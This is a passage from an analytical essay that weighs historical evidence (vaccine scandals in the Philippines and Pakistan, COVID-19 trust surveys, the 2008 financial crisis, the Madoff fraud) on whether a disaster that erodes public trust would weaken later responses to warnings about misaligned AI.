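| Vaccines are important | Any agreement | 99% | 60–80% | 96% |
| Vaccines are safe | Any agreement | 98% | 60–80% | 92% |
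| Vaccines are effective | Any agreement | 98% | 60–80% | 95% |

Even the milder fall is serious, because measles is so contagious that health authorities aim to vaccinate 95% of children, and by 2018 at least a fifth of Filipinos did not agree that vaccines were important. But the press reported a much larger fall. Cebu Daily News' *Most Filipinos no longer agree with vaccinations* treated the 32% as though it included everyone who agreed. The Inquirer editorial claimed a fall from nearly 100% to between 20% and 30%, apparently by comparing any agreement in 2015 with strong agreement in 2018.

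De Figueiredo and colleagues had six surveys from the Philippines, more than from any other country. They estimated that strong agreement fell by about 23 percentage points on each of the three questions between November 2015 and December 2019. Agreement had partly recovered by then from its low point in 2018. For safety, the plausible range for the fall was 6 to 40 points. Surveys differed in the answers they offered between the two extremes, so to compare them the researchers had to assume that people with the strongest views would choose "strongly agree" whatever the other options were.

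Larson and colleagues wrote that the Philippines had reacted with "outrage and political turmoil" while some other countries simply adjusted their guidance. The physician Antonio Dans, the dengue researcher Scott Halstead and others published a reply defending the outcry. Larson's team answered that it had only measured the drop in confidence, which had several causes, and that many of the critics' arguments might be true. It denied receiving money from Sanofi but added a funding statement, which the paper had lacked. The statement listed GSK, another vaccine manufacturer, among the group's funders.

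The critics had reason to think the anger was partly justified. Dans, Dans and colleagues (2018) argued that selective reporting of the vaccine's trial results had masked the possible harm of mass vaccination. Dyer (2017), in *Philippines halts dengue immunisation campaign owing to safety risk*, reports that the World Health Organization warned in July 2016 that Dengvaxia might endanger people who had never had dengue, and that the campaign continued unchanged. In a newspaper column, Halstead was less critical of Philippine officials, noting that the revised trial data became available only after vaccinations had begun. Parents could reasonably trust Sanofi or the dengue programme less after this. They had much less reason to doubt the measles vaccine, which had a decades-long safety record.

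### The measles outbreak

Measles killed hundreds of Filipino children in 2019. The health department declared an outbreak in five regions on 7 February, and it spread to all 17 within weeks, according to *Philippines* (2020), an update from the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC). *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* (2019) reports 42,000 cases and more than 500 deaths that year by October, with nearly three times as many cases as in the same period of 2018. Ong-Lim gives totals of 70,000 cases and 841 deaths, which probably cover both 2018 and 2019. Polio returned in September 2019, 19 years after the country eliminated it.

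The timing makes it implausible that Dengvaxia caused all of this. The measles outbreak began on the southern island of Mindanao in late 2017 (UNICEF-WHO, 2019), about when Sanofi made its announcement. That was too early for the scandal to have left many children unprotected. The virus spread because children had been missing doses for years. Ong-Lim shows that the share of fully immunised children was already declining, and describes shortages of a combined vaccine and poor communication between the health department and the local governments that run clinics. A health official added that village clinics often lacked staff, and that working parents sometimes had nobody to take their children there.

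The scandal seems to have done the most harm after the measles outbreak began. UNICEF and the WHO report that emergency vaccination in 2018 failed to stop the disease because health workers met more reluctance after the Dengvaxia affair. Nearly 21,000 people caught measles that year, and 199 died. *'I was terrified for my child'* (2023), a study based on interviews with 41 parents and health workers in one part of Metro Manila, also reports links between the controversy and refusal of the measles vaccine.

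This is the closest either case comes to the full sequence in the AI claim. A real danger appeared, officials called for action against it, and some of the public held back because of an earlier, separate failure. The size of the effect is unknown. The Philippine case has no equivalent of the comparison between Pakistani districts, and the health secretary, Francisco Duque, said only that hesitancy had "contributed to the already worsening problem of low vaccine coverage". An outbreak of some size was likely even without the scandal.

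### COVID-19 as a test of lasting distrust

Three years after Sanofi's announcement, the Philippine government had to prepare to offer its people another new vaccine, this time for COVID-19. If distrust had lasted, fewer Filipinos should have accepted it, and the early figures seem to fit that prediction. *Dengue and COVID-19 infections in the ASEAN region* reports that in August 2021 only 11% of Filipinos were fully vaccinated, compared with 18% of Indonesians, 22% of Thais and 47% of Malaysians.

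But Vietnam, which had not been through the Dengvaxia scandal, had reached only 7%. Vaccines were still scarce that summer, so a low rate could reflect either refusal or short supply. *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* record a speaker's view that fear left over from Dengvaxia reduced COVID-19 vaccination in the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. Malaysia's figure doesn't fit that view well, since only Singapore had vaccinated a larger share of its people.

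Later uptake is no better as a test of trust, because the Philippines imposed a strict vaccine mandate, as *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* notes. Someone who accepts a vaccine to keep a job may not trust it.

The more informative 2024 survey found that 92% of Filipinos thought vaccines were safe, 6 points below the 2015 figure. Some of the loss remained nearly seven years later, though the pandemic may have contributed to it. Most people who had stopped agreeing that vaccines were important now agreed again, but the recovery may be weaker than it looks because the 2024 figures do not show how many people agree strongly. The recovery also came too late for the children who caught measles in 2018 and 2019, so for step 4, the timing of the second danger mattered more than whether trust would eventually return.

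### Deception, disclosure and organised opponents

The CIA deceived Pakistani parents, whereas Sanofi told Filipino parents something true, though its critics thought it should have done so sooner. The two cases cannot settle whether honesty limited the damage, because they were studied differently. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured vaccinations in Pakistan and compared districts. The Philippine surveys measured opinions before and after, with no comparison group, and opinion is only a rough guide to behaviour. Across countries, de Figueiredo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe and the share of parents who reported having a child vaccinated.

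Disclosure evidently does not have to cause a crisis, since other countries received the same announcement and some responded by changing the label and the guidelines. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Philippines, which had been the first country in Asia to use the vaccine in mass immunisation and so had more worried parents. Still, Larson argues in LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* that the announcement inflamed existing political tensions.

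Organised groups made the damage worse in both countries. The Pakistani Taliban gave parents an explanation that went far beyond the facts, and repeated it through mosques and illegal radio stations. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell more where more people avoided or distrusted mainstream media, and where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. The survey behind these measures dates from 2013, after the ruse became public, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But if news of the ruse alone had done the damage, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed the mainstream press.

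In the Philippines the most effective critics worked for the state. They could summon witnesses, order autopsies and file lawsuits, and television carried the results across the country. Many had a political reason to continue, because a previous president had approved the programme. A government lawyer's claim that a vaccine killed children can worry almost anyone, whereas the Taliban's messages mostly persuaded people who already sympathised with it.

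An AI misuse disaster would probably offer similar opportunities. A new government could blame its predecessor for failing to regulate, and companies that oppose regulation could argue that the experts who missed the fraud should not be trusted about anything else. The evidence from Pakistan suggests it would matter a great deal whether such groups already had an audience when the disaster came.

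In these cases, however, distrust made parents treat a technology as more dangerous than it was, whereas the AI claim is that distrust would make people treat AI as less dangerous than it is. Filipinos readily believed Sanofi's bad news about its own product, and many believed far worse, but they rejected the reassurance that came afterwards. A warning about misalignment is also bad news about a technology, so people as suspicious as these parents might be quick to accept it.

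The vaccine cases are more worrying for AI if the danger can be reduced only with the help of people the public distrusts. A Filipino mother could be afraid of measles and still refuse the vaccine because she was more afraid of the person giving it. A government that wanted to contain a misaligned AI system might have to ask voters to accept a powerful inspection agency or monitoring by other AI systems, and voters could refuse both even if they fully believed the warning.

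## COVID-19 and trust in scientists

Each vaccine scandal began with one organisation's actions, while COVID-19 had no culprit whom everyone accepted. But AI researchers might recognise the position of scientists in the pandemic, who warned of a danger and gave advice that many people came to resent. Soares used the pandemic to argue that governments neglect warnings. It is also the best-documented case of how a disaster affects trust in the people who give warnings, and the return of measles has since shown how Americans respond to a new one.

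COVID-19 is an imperfect comparison for an AI misuse disaster. Governments ordered lockdowns on scientific advice, so people who hated lockdowns had a more direct reason to be angry with scientists than victims of AI-enabled fraud would have to be angry with AI researchers.

### Collapse, return or split

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. They can answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" or "none at all". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) gives the results up to October 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,111 people. In the table, each party includes people who lean towards it.

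| Survey | All adults: a great deal | All adults: at least a fair amount | Republicans: at least a fair amount | Democrats: at least a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 39% | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| October 2023 | 23% | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2024 | 26% | 76% | 66% | 88% |
| October 2025 | 28% | 77% | 65% | 90% |

Americans' confidence in scientists fell by 14 percentage points in three and a half years, but it did not collapse. About three-quarters still had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, and scientists still ranked well above business leaders and elected officials.

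The share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence was already 86% in January 2019, a year before the pandemic, so the later decline was not simply a return to normal after an early surge. Among Democrats, however, the share with a great deal of confidence did follow that pattern, rising from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020 and returning to 44% by October 2025. Among Republicans, that share was 27% in both January 2019 and April 2020, and had fallen to 13% by October 2025. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has changed little since.

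Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues that the pandemic continued a long-term polarization, with trust and distrust both increasing, and that trust has not declined universally. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973, supports this over the longer run. Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for fifty years, while over the past two decades the share with a great deal of confidence rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Pew's shorter series fits Hyde's account less well, because Democrats' trust ended up about where it started and only Republicans' trust changed.

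Some of the partisan gap comes from people changing party rather than changing their minds. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than fifty years of surveys. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, the gap grew largely because groups with lower trust in scientists moved towards the Republican Party. That process is too slow to explain much of a 22-point fall in 20 months.

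It is also unclear how much of the fall had to do with scientists. Pew asked about eight groups, including police officers and business leaders, and confidence in all eight fell between 2020 and 2023. The pandemic may have spread distrust very widely, or trust in scientists may have fallen as part of a general loss of faith in institutions. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication whom Pearson interviewed, favours the second explanation. In either case, people lost trust in some groups that had little to do with the virus, as step 3 of the AI claim requires.

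### How a health question becomes a party question

Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* quotes Cary Funk, who used to lead Pew's research on science, as saying that Americans' views of medical scientists were not particularly divided by politics before the outbreak. Within two years, party affiliation was one of the best predictors of whether an American trusted scientists.

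Cues from political leaders were part of the reason. Most people cannot check an epidemiologist's work, so they look to politicians they already trust. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat told Pearson that some American politicians had realised in the mid-1990s that they could mobilise people who were becoming critical of higher education, and cast academics as an elite out of touch with ordinary citizens. When the pandemic came, that message already had an audience, much as the Taliban's message had in Pakistan.

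A party leader's cues can also change opponents' views. Undark describes a study of attitudes to scientific expertise between 2016 and 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, when he often dismissed scientists. The study found that about 12% of American adults became more sceptical in response, while 20% became more trusting. If a party leader mocked warnings about misaligned AI, supporters might likewise worry less while everyone else worried more, which would politicize the question without lowering average concern.

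People also judge scientists' motives. Jamieson argues that many people object more to the policies that follow from a scientific finding than to the finding itself. Someone who opposes regulation can respond to evidence that supports it by doubting the evidence, or by deciding that the scientist wanted the regulation all along. People can suspect AI warnings for the same reason, since the warnings nearly always come with a request for regulation.

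Changes in advice can also reduce trust. In a new epidemic, honest scientists should change their advice as they learn more, but a listener may not know that. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the scientists advising her are honest, and that dishonest ones would change their advice 90% of the time. If she expects honest scientists to change theirs 80% of the time, a reversal lowers her belief in their honesty only to 78%. If she thinks honest scientists get it right the first time and change their advice only 10% of the time, the same reversal lowers her belief to 31%. Jamieson thinks scientists lost some trust in the pandemic because they failed to say that new research would appear and conclusions might change. Hyde similarly thinks misconceptions about how science works leave room for ideology, and recommends teaching people about the limitations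 of science.

This matters in practice for people who warn about AI because they often revise their forecasts. If a researcher says in advance what would change her mind, listeners have less reason to see a later revision as a lie.

Funk also noticed that conservatives who had once distrusted particular specialists, such as climate researchers, began to distrust scientists in general. This is closer to step 3 than anything in the Pew figures, but it is one expert's observation, and she gives no measurement of it.

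### Countries where trust held or rose

The pandemic affected trust in scientists differently from place to place. Surveys early in the outbreak found rising trust in Germany, according to *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of South African internet users. Polytechnique Insights' *Science under suspicion* reports that 80% of people in France trust science. In *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) asked more than 2,000 British adults how their trust in scientists had changed, and found that it had both grown and become more polarized. According to Gavi's *Why some people don't trust science*, a third of Britons gained trust during the pandemic and 7% lost it.

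The British gain may not have lasted. Pearson cites a survey published in April 2026 in which 84% of people in Britain had at least some trust in science, but the share who trusted it a lot had dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34%. A researcher whose data ended in 2021 would have concluded that the disaster strengthened trust, even though data from 2021 onward might suggest that it weakened trust. Public trust in the month after an AI disaster would likewise be a poor guide to trust when the next warning came.

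The political side that distrusts scientists also varies by country. In the survey by Cologna and colleagues, people on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain. In Indonesia and Malaysia, lower trust was associated with being on the left or had no link to politics. These results fit the team's suspicion that political leaders matter more than ideology. If so, nobody can tell from ideology alone which party would come to reject AI warnings.

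However, general trust in scientists did not ensure that people accepted specific advice. In a 2025 poll covering 28 countries, 76% of people trusted scientists, about the same as teachers and far more than government leaders. Yet Heidi Larson's team found that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines fell during the pandemic in 52 of 55 countries. People who say they trust AI researchers could likewise reject what those researchers say about a particular system. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* adds that many surveys do not distinguish between trust in scientists, in institutions and in the scientific system as a whole.

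### What earlier epidemics did to young adults

Early in the pandemic, some people hoped it would make the public value expertise more. In *Revenge of the experts*, Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2021) tested this idea on earlier epidemics. They combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with a database of epidemics since 1970, including cholera, Ebola and H1N1 influenza. They focused on people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when people form lasting attitudes, according to one psychological theory.

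For each respondent, the economists calculated the share of the country's population that epidemics had affected, averaged over the years when the respondent was in that age range. In simplified form, they then estimated:

trust in scientists = β × exposure at 18–25 + country effect + birth-year effect + country's age trend + personal characteristics

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries such as Niger and Norway, and the birth-year effect removes differences between generations that are common to all countries. The remaining comparison is mostly between people in the same country who were young adults during an epidemic and people who were not.

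β came out at −3.454. The most exposed respondents had an average of 3.2% of their country's population affected, so they were about 11 percentage points less likely to trust scientists than people with no exposure (3.454 × 0.032 = 0.11). The average level of trust was 76%. This is an extreme case, as more than half the sample had no exposure at all.

Exposed people had more doubts about scientists, especially about their honesty, but exposure had no significant effect on whether they trusted science or thought it would improve life for the next generation. Nor did it reduce their trust in doctors, nurses and hospitals. Exposed people were less likely to believe that university scientists are open about who pays for their work, but in the economists' main estimate they were not significantly less likely to believe that these scientists mean to benefit the public. They were less likely to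 believe either of these things about scientists who work for companies.

*Does medium matter?* (2026) reports that US conservatives have lost trust in scientists, although nearly everyone still believes in science. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which Americans lost confidence in federal health agencies but not in their own doctors. Most people have met their doctor but have never met an AI safety researcher, so AI warnings would come from the kind of source that lost trust in these studies.

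People who had learned about science only at primary school, or not at all, accounted for the loss of trust in scientists. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with research may take open disagreement between scientists as a sign of bias or dishonesty, but they had no data on what scientists said during the past epidemics, so this is still a guess. AI researchers often disagree in public about misalignment, and if the guess is right, a disaster would make their disagreements more damaging.

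The distrust also affected behaviour. People exposed as young adults were less likely to think vaccines are safe and less likely to have had their children vaccinated. At the highest level of exposure, the estimates imply a difference of about 15 percentage points in belief that vaccines are safe and 4 points in child vaccination.

These effects can last a long time. *Mishandled public health and other disasters erode young people's trust in politicians* (City St George's, 2022) describes related research in which highly exposed people were 5.1 points less likely to have confidence in the government and 7.2 points less likely to think elections were honest. The effects faded only gradually as people aged. This is stronger evidence than the vaccine scandals for step 4 of the AI claim, that distrust persists.

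But the effect appears only in people who were 18 to 25 at the time. If adult ages span about 60 years, an 11-point loss in an eight-year age group lowers average trust by only about 1.5 points. The American fall in trust after 2020 was roughly nine times as large and occurred mostly on one side of politics, so most of it must have another cause.

### When measles came back

Lower trust matters for the AI claim only if it changes how people respond to the next warning, and measles provided a test of this. HealthDay's *Kindergarten Vaccine Exemptions Hit Record High, New CDC Data Shows* reports that the United States had 2,289 measles cases in 2025, the most in any year since 1992, and already had 2,566 in 2026 by 14 August.

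A large measles outbreak began in West Texas in January 2025. American children normally get their first measles vaccine at 12 months or later, but on 7 March the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended earlier doses for infants in the affected counties. Researchers at the health data company Truveta checked the records of Texas infants and found that the share of first doses given early rose from 0.7% between 2020 and January 2025 to 20.1% in March and April 2025. CIDRAP's *Texas measles outbreak may have spurred parents to vaccinate infants* reports that the rise began in February, before the CDC's advice.

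A different outbreak in 2019 prompted similar recommendations, but only 1.7% of first doses were early. Texan parents evidently responded far more strongly after the pandemic than before it, the opposite of what step 5 predicts. However, the two outbreaks differed, and the 2025 figure covers only the two months of greatest alarm. The researchers also studied only children who visited clinics regularly, whose parents probably already trusted doctors.

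Adults also responded when the outbreak spread to New Mexico. *Measles Outbreak*, by Stanislawski, Romero and colleagues, reports 61,592 doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine there between January and late September 2025, 55% more than in the same period of 2024. Doses for children rose by 18% and doses for adults by 291%. Vaccinations across the state rose above the previous year's level within two weeks of the outbreak's declaration. The health department had made vaccination easier with 60 mobile clinics, so the increase reflects convenience as well as alarm. The department also used a telephone helpline it had set up for COVID-19, so although the pandemic had damaged trust, it had also left people and equipment that could be used in the next emergency.

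Parents who had already refused the vaccine were harder to persuade. In Gaines County, where the Texas outbreak started, coverage among kindergartners rose by just over two percentage points, to 80%, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Patient Care Online's *Measles Outbreak Fails to Push MMR Rates to Herd Immunity Levels* reports that 53.6% of eligible children had received a timely first dose when a 2022 outbreak began in Ohio, and that this rate did not change afterwards.

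A minority who refuse to cooperate may matter less for AI than for measles. If one family in ten refuses the measles vaccine, coverage falls short of the 95% target, whereas governments can restrict AI with the support of a bare majority. Distrust would then be dangerous mainly if it became concentrated in a party large enough to block legislation, and after COVID-19 it did become concentrated in one party.

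### Distrust or government policy

Routine vaccination seems to fit the AI claim better. The share of American kindergartners with their MMR doses fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Exemptions from at least one vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in the final year alone. All of the increase in exemptions since 2019–20 has been on religious or personal grounds, which suggests that more parents were choosing to refuse.

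Most of the fall in vaccination coverage came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025 and put the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in charge of the health department. CIDRAP's *US childhood vaccination rates continue to fall, CDC data show* reports that coverage had already dropped to 92.7% by 2023–24, which accounts for 2.5 of the 2.8 points. Distrust from the pandemic and missed appointments are both possible causes of that earlier fall. Becca Harkleroad, who heads an organisation of Texas school nurses, told the Tribune that the children who started kindergarten in 2025 were born around 2020, when many families skipped check-ups.

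State rules also affect the figures. In 2025, Texas began letting parents download an exemption form instead of waiting for one in the post. Measles exemptions among kindergartners then rose by more than half a percentage point, the largest one-year increase in over a decade, but measles vaccination coverage also rose slightly, from 93.2% to 93.3%. Some parents may have vaccinated their children and filed the form anyway because it was easier to get than the child's records. In Mississippi, exemptions jumped as soon as a federal court opened the way for religious ones in 2023. KTVZ reports that California, Connecticut, Maine and New York, which accept only medical exemptions, all reach 95% coverage. Distrustful parents presumably live in those states too, but the law gives them fewer ways to act on their distrust.

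By 2026, President Trump had signed an order limiting childhood vaccinations and splitting the MMR vaccine into separate shots, according to KSL's *US kindergarten vaccine coverage falls, CDC says*. A parent who refused a vaccine might therefore have been following the government's advice. Rozansky reports that confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies as sources of trustworthy information fell during 2025, after the change of government. People may trust or distrust an agency according to who runs it, and a public body set up to give AI warnings could lose half its audience at each election.

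The administration also used public distrust to justify its decisions. Pearson reports that a 2025 executive order cited the fall in confidence in scientists, and that officials have justified cuts to research budgets by claiming that science is untrustworthy. By then confidence had stopped falling, and voters were not asking for such large cuts. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 84% of Americans, including 76% of Republicans, called government investment in research worthwhile, though 54% of Republicans thought private investment would be enough for scientific progress. A government that wanted to ignore a warning about AI could cite falling trust in the same way, even if most of its own voters still believed the people who gave the warning.

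## The 2008 financial crisis and the Madoff fraud

In the vaccine scandals and the pandemic, both the shock and the later call for action concerned health. The 2008 financial crisis allows a different test, because the next great emergency for the people it hurt was COVID-19, which had nothing to do with banks. Many people could also be blamed for the financial crisis, which was mostly not true of COVID-19. In December 2008, during the crisis, a huge fraud by the American financier Bernard Madoff was exposed. Court records listed the victims' addresses, so economists could estimate how much business honest advisers near them lost.

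### How people vote after a financial crisis

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, compared the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of 103 banking crises. They could classify far-right parties only from 1919 onwards. In the five years after a crisis began, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to about 13%. The far left made no comparable gain.

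A banking crisis usually brings a recession, so the economists also looked at recessions without a banking crisis. Some of these were deeper than the average financial recession, so the comparison helps show whether hardship alone explains the result. The table gives the estimated rise in the far-right vote, relative to its earlier level, by the fifth year of each kind of downturn.

| Period | Recession with a financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Very deep recession without a financial crisis |
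|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–2014, without the Second World War | 33% | 8% | 12% |
| 1919–1938 | 38% | 22% | 26% |
| 1950–2014 | 36% | 9% | 29% |

Since 1950, ordinary recessions have had little effect on the far-right vote, but between the wars it rose substantially after every kind of downturn. The comparison between financial crises and very deep recessions is less certain, because the 29% in the last row has such a wide margin of error that the true figure could be zero or well above the figure for financial crises. In the full sample, the difference between the two is statistically significant for the first four years but not for the fifth.

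Governing also became harder after financial crises, but only after those since the Second World War. The governing parties' share of the vote was about 4.4 percentage points lower than usual, and parliament contained one more party on average. The chance that two randomly chosen members of parliament belonged to different parties was about 6 percentage points higher. Funke and colleagues found that governments came close to collapse more often when parliaments were more fragmented. This matters for step 6 of the AI claim because a divided parliament could fail to act on a warning even if most of its members believed it.

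The economists suggest three reasons why financial crises are different. Voters may see them as inexcusable, the result of bad policy and favouritism, whereas they forgive a government for an oil shock or a natural disaster. Voters may also resent bank bailouts. Or financial crises may do more social damage, for example by setting creditors against debtors. The economists did not test these explanations. The first closely resembles lc's explanation of why Three Mile Island led to more regulation than COVID-19 did. It also fits the finding that support for governments rose for a while after very deep recessions without a financial crisis.

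If blame is what matters, the political effect of an AI misuse disaster would depend on whether voters thought someone should have prevented it. They would probably think so if criminals had spent months exploiting a well-known weakness in a company's model.

Votes are only indirect evidence about trust, since people can punish a government without doubting experts. Surveys show that trust also fell. *The recession generation* reports a substantial decline in political trust in Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. *The European trust crisis and the rise of populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2018) found that, across European regions, trust in national and European political institutions fell as unemployment rose. Trust in other people changed little or not at all.

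The effect on voting was mostly temporary. The far right's gains peaked about five years after a crisis began and were no longer statistically significant after the eighth year. Within ten years, nearly all the measures had returned to their earlier levels. But in a later article, *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*, the same economists argue that the populist surge after 2008 lasted longer than those after earlier crises.

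National averages can also hide groups whose trust has not recovered. A Jacques Delors Centre policy brief, written before the 2024 European elections, found that trust in the European Parliament appeared to have rebounded at country level but not among people with less income and education. Even the shorter estimate of five to eight years matters for step 4, because AI could advance a great deal in that time.

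### From the financial crisis to the lockdowns

One study, *Ask not what your country can do for you* (Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues, 2023), comes close to testing the whole sequence. It examined whether Europeans who had lost trust because of the financial crisis behaved differently when COVID-19 arrived. It could not follow the same individuals for over a decade, so it compared 138 regions in 16 countries.

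They measured a region's exposure by the share of its economy that came from construction before the crisis. Builders depend on borrowing and on the property market, and both collapsed in 2008. Spain alone lost about 500,000 construction jobs that year. For mistrust, the economists used about 260,000 answers to the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2018, on subjects such as parliament, politicians, the courts and other people. In simplified form, they estimated:

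mistrust = δ × (after 2008 × construction share) + construction share effect + country effect + year effect + regional characteristics

δ shows how much more mistrust rose after 2008 in regions that relied more on construction. It was positive and statistically significant for every political institution except the police. Mistrust of other people also rose, though Algan and colleagues had found little or no such effect. Before the crisis, mistrust had followed similar trends in regions with large and small building industries once the economists allowed for differences between countries.

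They then used Google's records of phone locations to see how much people cut their movements in early 2020. They thought distrustful people might either ignore the rules or stay at home because they believed nobody else would protect them. Earlier research pointed to the first possibility, since people in places with more trust had generally cut their movements more.

The new study found the same pattern, with people reducing their movements less in regions where the level of mistrust was high. But they reduced them more in regions where the financial crisis had caused a larger rise in mistrust. For each standard deviation of additional mistrust in institutions, visits to shops and leisure venues fell by a further 13.8 percentage points, about 39% of the average fall.

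Real regions differed by much less than a standard deviation. If construction made up 8% of one region's economy and 6% of another's, the estimates imply that mistrust rose by only about 0.08 standard deviations more in the first region and visits fell by about one point more. The paper describes far larger effects for each percentage point of construction, but if those were right, two additional points would have cut visits by more than 100%, which is impossible.

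Aghajanian and colleagues think people were "taking matters into their own hands" because they feared the government would not protect them. The strongest evidence is that the additional fall was much larger for grocery shops, pharmacies and parks, which people could often still visit, so those who stayed away were often doing more than obeying the law.

Another result is harder to explain as self-protection. Under looser restrictions, people in the regions where mistrust had increased most cut their movements less than others did. They cut them more only when the rules were strict. People protecting themselves would presumably not have waited for strict rules, although the strictest rules tended to apply where the virus was worst.

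A more basic problem is that the economists compared each region's behaviour in the pandemic with a predicted change in mistrust, not the observed one. The predicted change is the region's construction share multiplied by δ. The second stage therefore shows that people in regions with a larger construction share stayed at home more. Mistrust explains this only if construction affected their behaviour in no other way.

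The economists acknowledge that they cannot test this directly. They checked whether faster economic recovery or greater caution about risk could explain the result, and the estimate hardly changed. In the journal version, Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues (2026) say only that the result is consistent with people putting their own safety first.

The effect did not last. After governments tightened their rules again in late October 2020, people in the more affected regions no longer made significantly fewer trips, and they spent slightly less time at home than people elsewhere. The economists suggest that mistrust had turned into weariness with official guidance, or that responses had become politically polarized. They treat this result cautiously, because by then the pandemic had changed what people thought of their governments.

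If their reading of the first months is right, people can distrust the authorities and still respond strongly to a danger, which is evidence against a simple version of step 5. But COVID-19 was killing people the public knew or could read about every day, and staying at home offered some protection whatever the government did. The danger from misaligned AI may be harder to see, and someone who stops using chatbots is hardly safer if a company loses control of its system. Protection would have to come mostly from governments and companies, so the reluctance of late 2020 may be a better guide to how people would respond to a long effort against misaligned AI.

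In elections between 2013 and 2017, regions where the financial crisis had caused a larger rise in mistrust gave more votes to populist and radical-left parties. The study found no significant effect on the far-right vote, although most of the far-right parties it covered also counted as populist. People may have protected themselves from the virus while withdrawing support from the established parties. A collective response to AI would probably need those parties' cooperation.

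### What honest advisers lost after Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. Estimates of the losses range from $10 billion to $50 billion, depending partly on whether they include profits that never existed. In 2000, the analyst Harry Markopolos began sending evidence against Madoff to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers. The SEC acted only after Madoff's son turned him in.

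Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied how the fraud affected other advisers. They removed duplicates from the list of Madoff's clients that a bankruptcy court released in February 2009 and found 10,276 names at 5,907 addresses. They left out companies, including funds that had passed their own clients' money to Madoff, because the list did not show who those clients were.

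Next they collected the annual filings of 3,951 American advisory firms that managed money. They excluded every firm known or alleged to have invested with Madoff, so the remaining firms had no part in his fraud. They measured a firm's exposure by the number of victims per 1,000 people in the states where it had clients, and compared 2006 and 2007 with 2009 and 2010. In simplified form:

log of money managed = β × (after December 2008 × exposure) + adviser effect + local effect for each year + other controls

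β was about −0.97. Exposure had a standard deviation of 0.051 victims per 1,000 people, so a firm with that much more exposure lost about 4.9% of the money it managed (0.97 × 0.051 = 0.049). Advisers with more victims near their offices also lost more client accounts, which suggests that people were leaving and that the fall was not just a matter of poor investment returns.

The firms' estimated losses add up to $363 billion, with other versions of the calculation giving between $318 billion and $430 billion. The wealth that Madoff's direct victims lost could explain less than 5% of this, so most of the money must have belonged to people who had lost nothing in the fraud.

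At least 27% of the withdrawals, about $97 billion, appear to have gone into bank deposits. Deposits grew by about 4% more in postal areas with at least one victim than in comparable areas without one. The economists could not trace the rest. Federal insurance covers most ordinary deposits, so savers did not need to trust the banker, even during a banking crisis. Moving out of shares was costly, because American shares returned 28% in 2009.

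A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the fraud raised an advisory firm's chance of going out of business in 2009 or 2010 by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 2.7%. There was no sign that the withdrawn money returned in the four years after the fraud came to light, even though markets recovered.

The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation for the withdrawals, since Madoff chose older and wealthier victims, many of them in places such as Florida where house prices had crashed. Gurun and colleagues controlled for local house prices and economic conditions, and compared advisers in areas with similar wealth, age and religious composition. They also repeated the analysis for other years, including those after the technology crash of 2000, and found no similar withdrawals in exposed areas before the fraud came to light. These checks make the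 link to Madoff fairly convincing. The $363 billion total is less certain because they extrapolated it from differences between areas. They think it may be too low, since national news of the fraud probably also frightened people in places without victims.

This is the best available measurement of step 3, the spillover of distrust. The clients' reaction was partly reasonable. Madoff was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, and the SEC had failed to stop him despite repeated tips, so his exposure was evidence that the SEC might have missed other frauds too. An AI-enabled fraud could likewise reveal a weakness in the supervision of every AI company, even if it involved only one company's model.

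### Which advisers kept their clients

Advisers who ran private investment funds, as Madoff in effect did, lost nearly three times as much business for a given level of exposure as those who managed individual clients' wealth. Resemblance to Madoff evidently mattered to clients. But whether an adviser had custody of clients' money made no statistically significant difference to withdrawals. Custody was the best indicator of the risk of theft, since an adviser who has it can steal clients' money far more easily. Gurun and colleagues suspect that many clients did not understand its importance.

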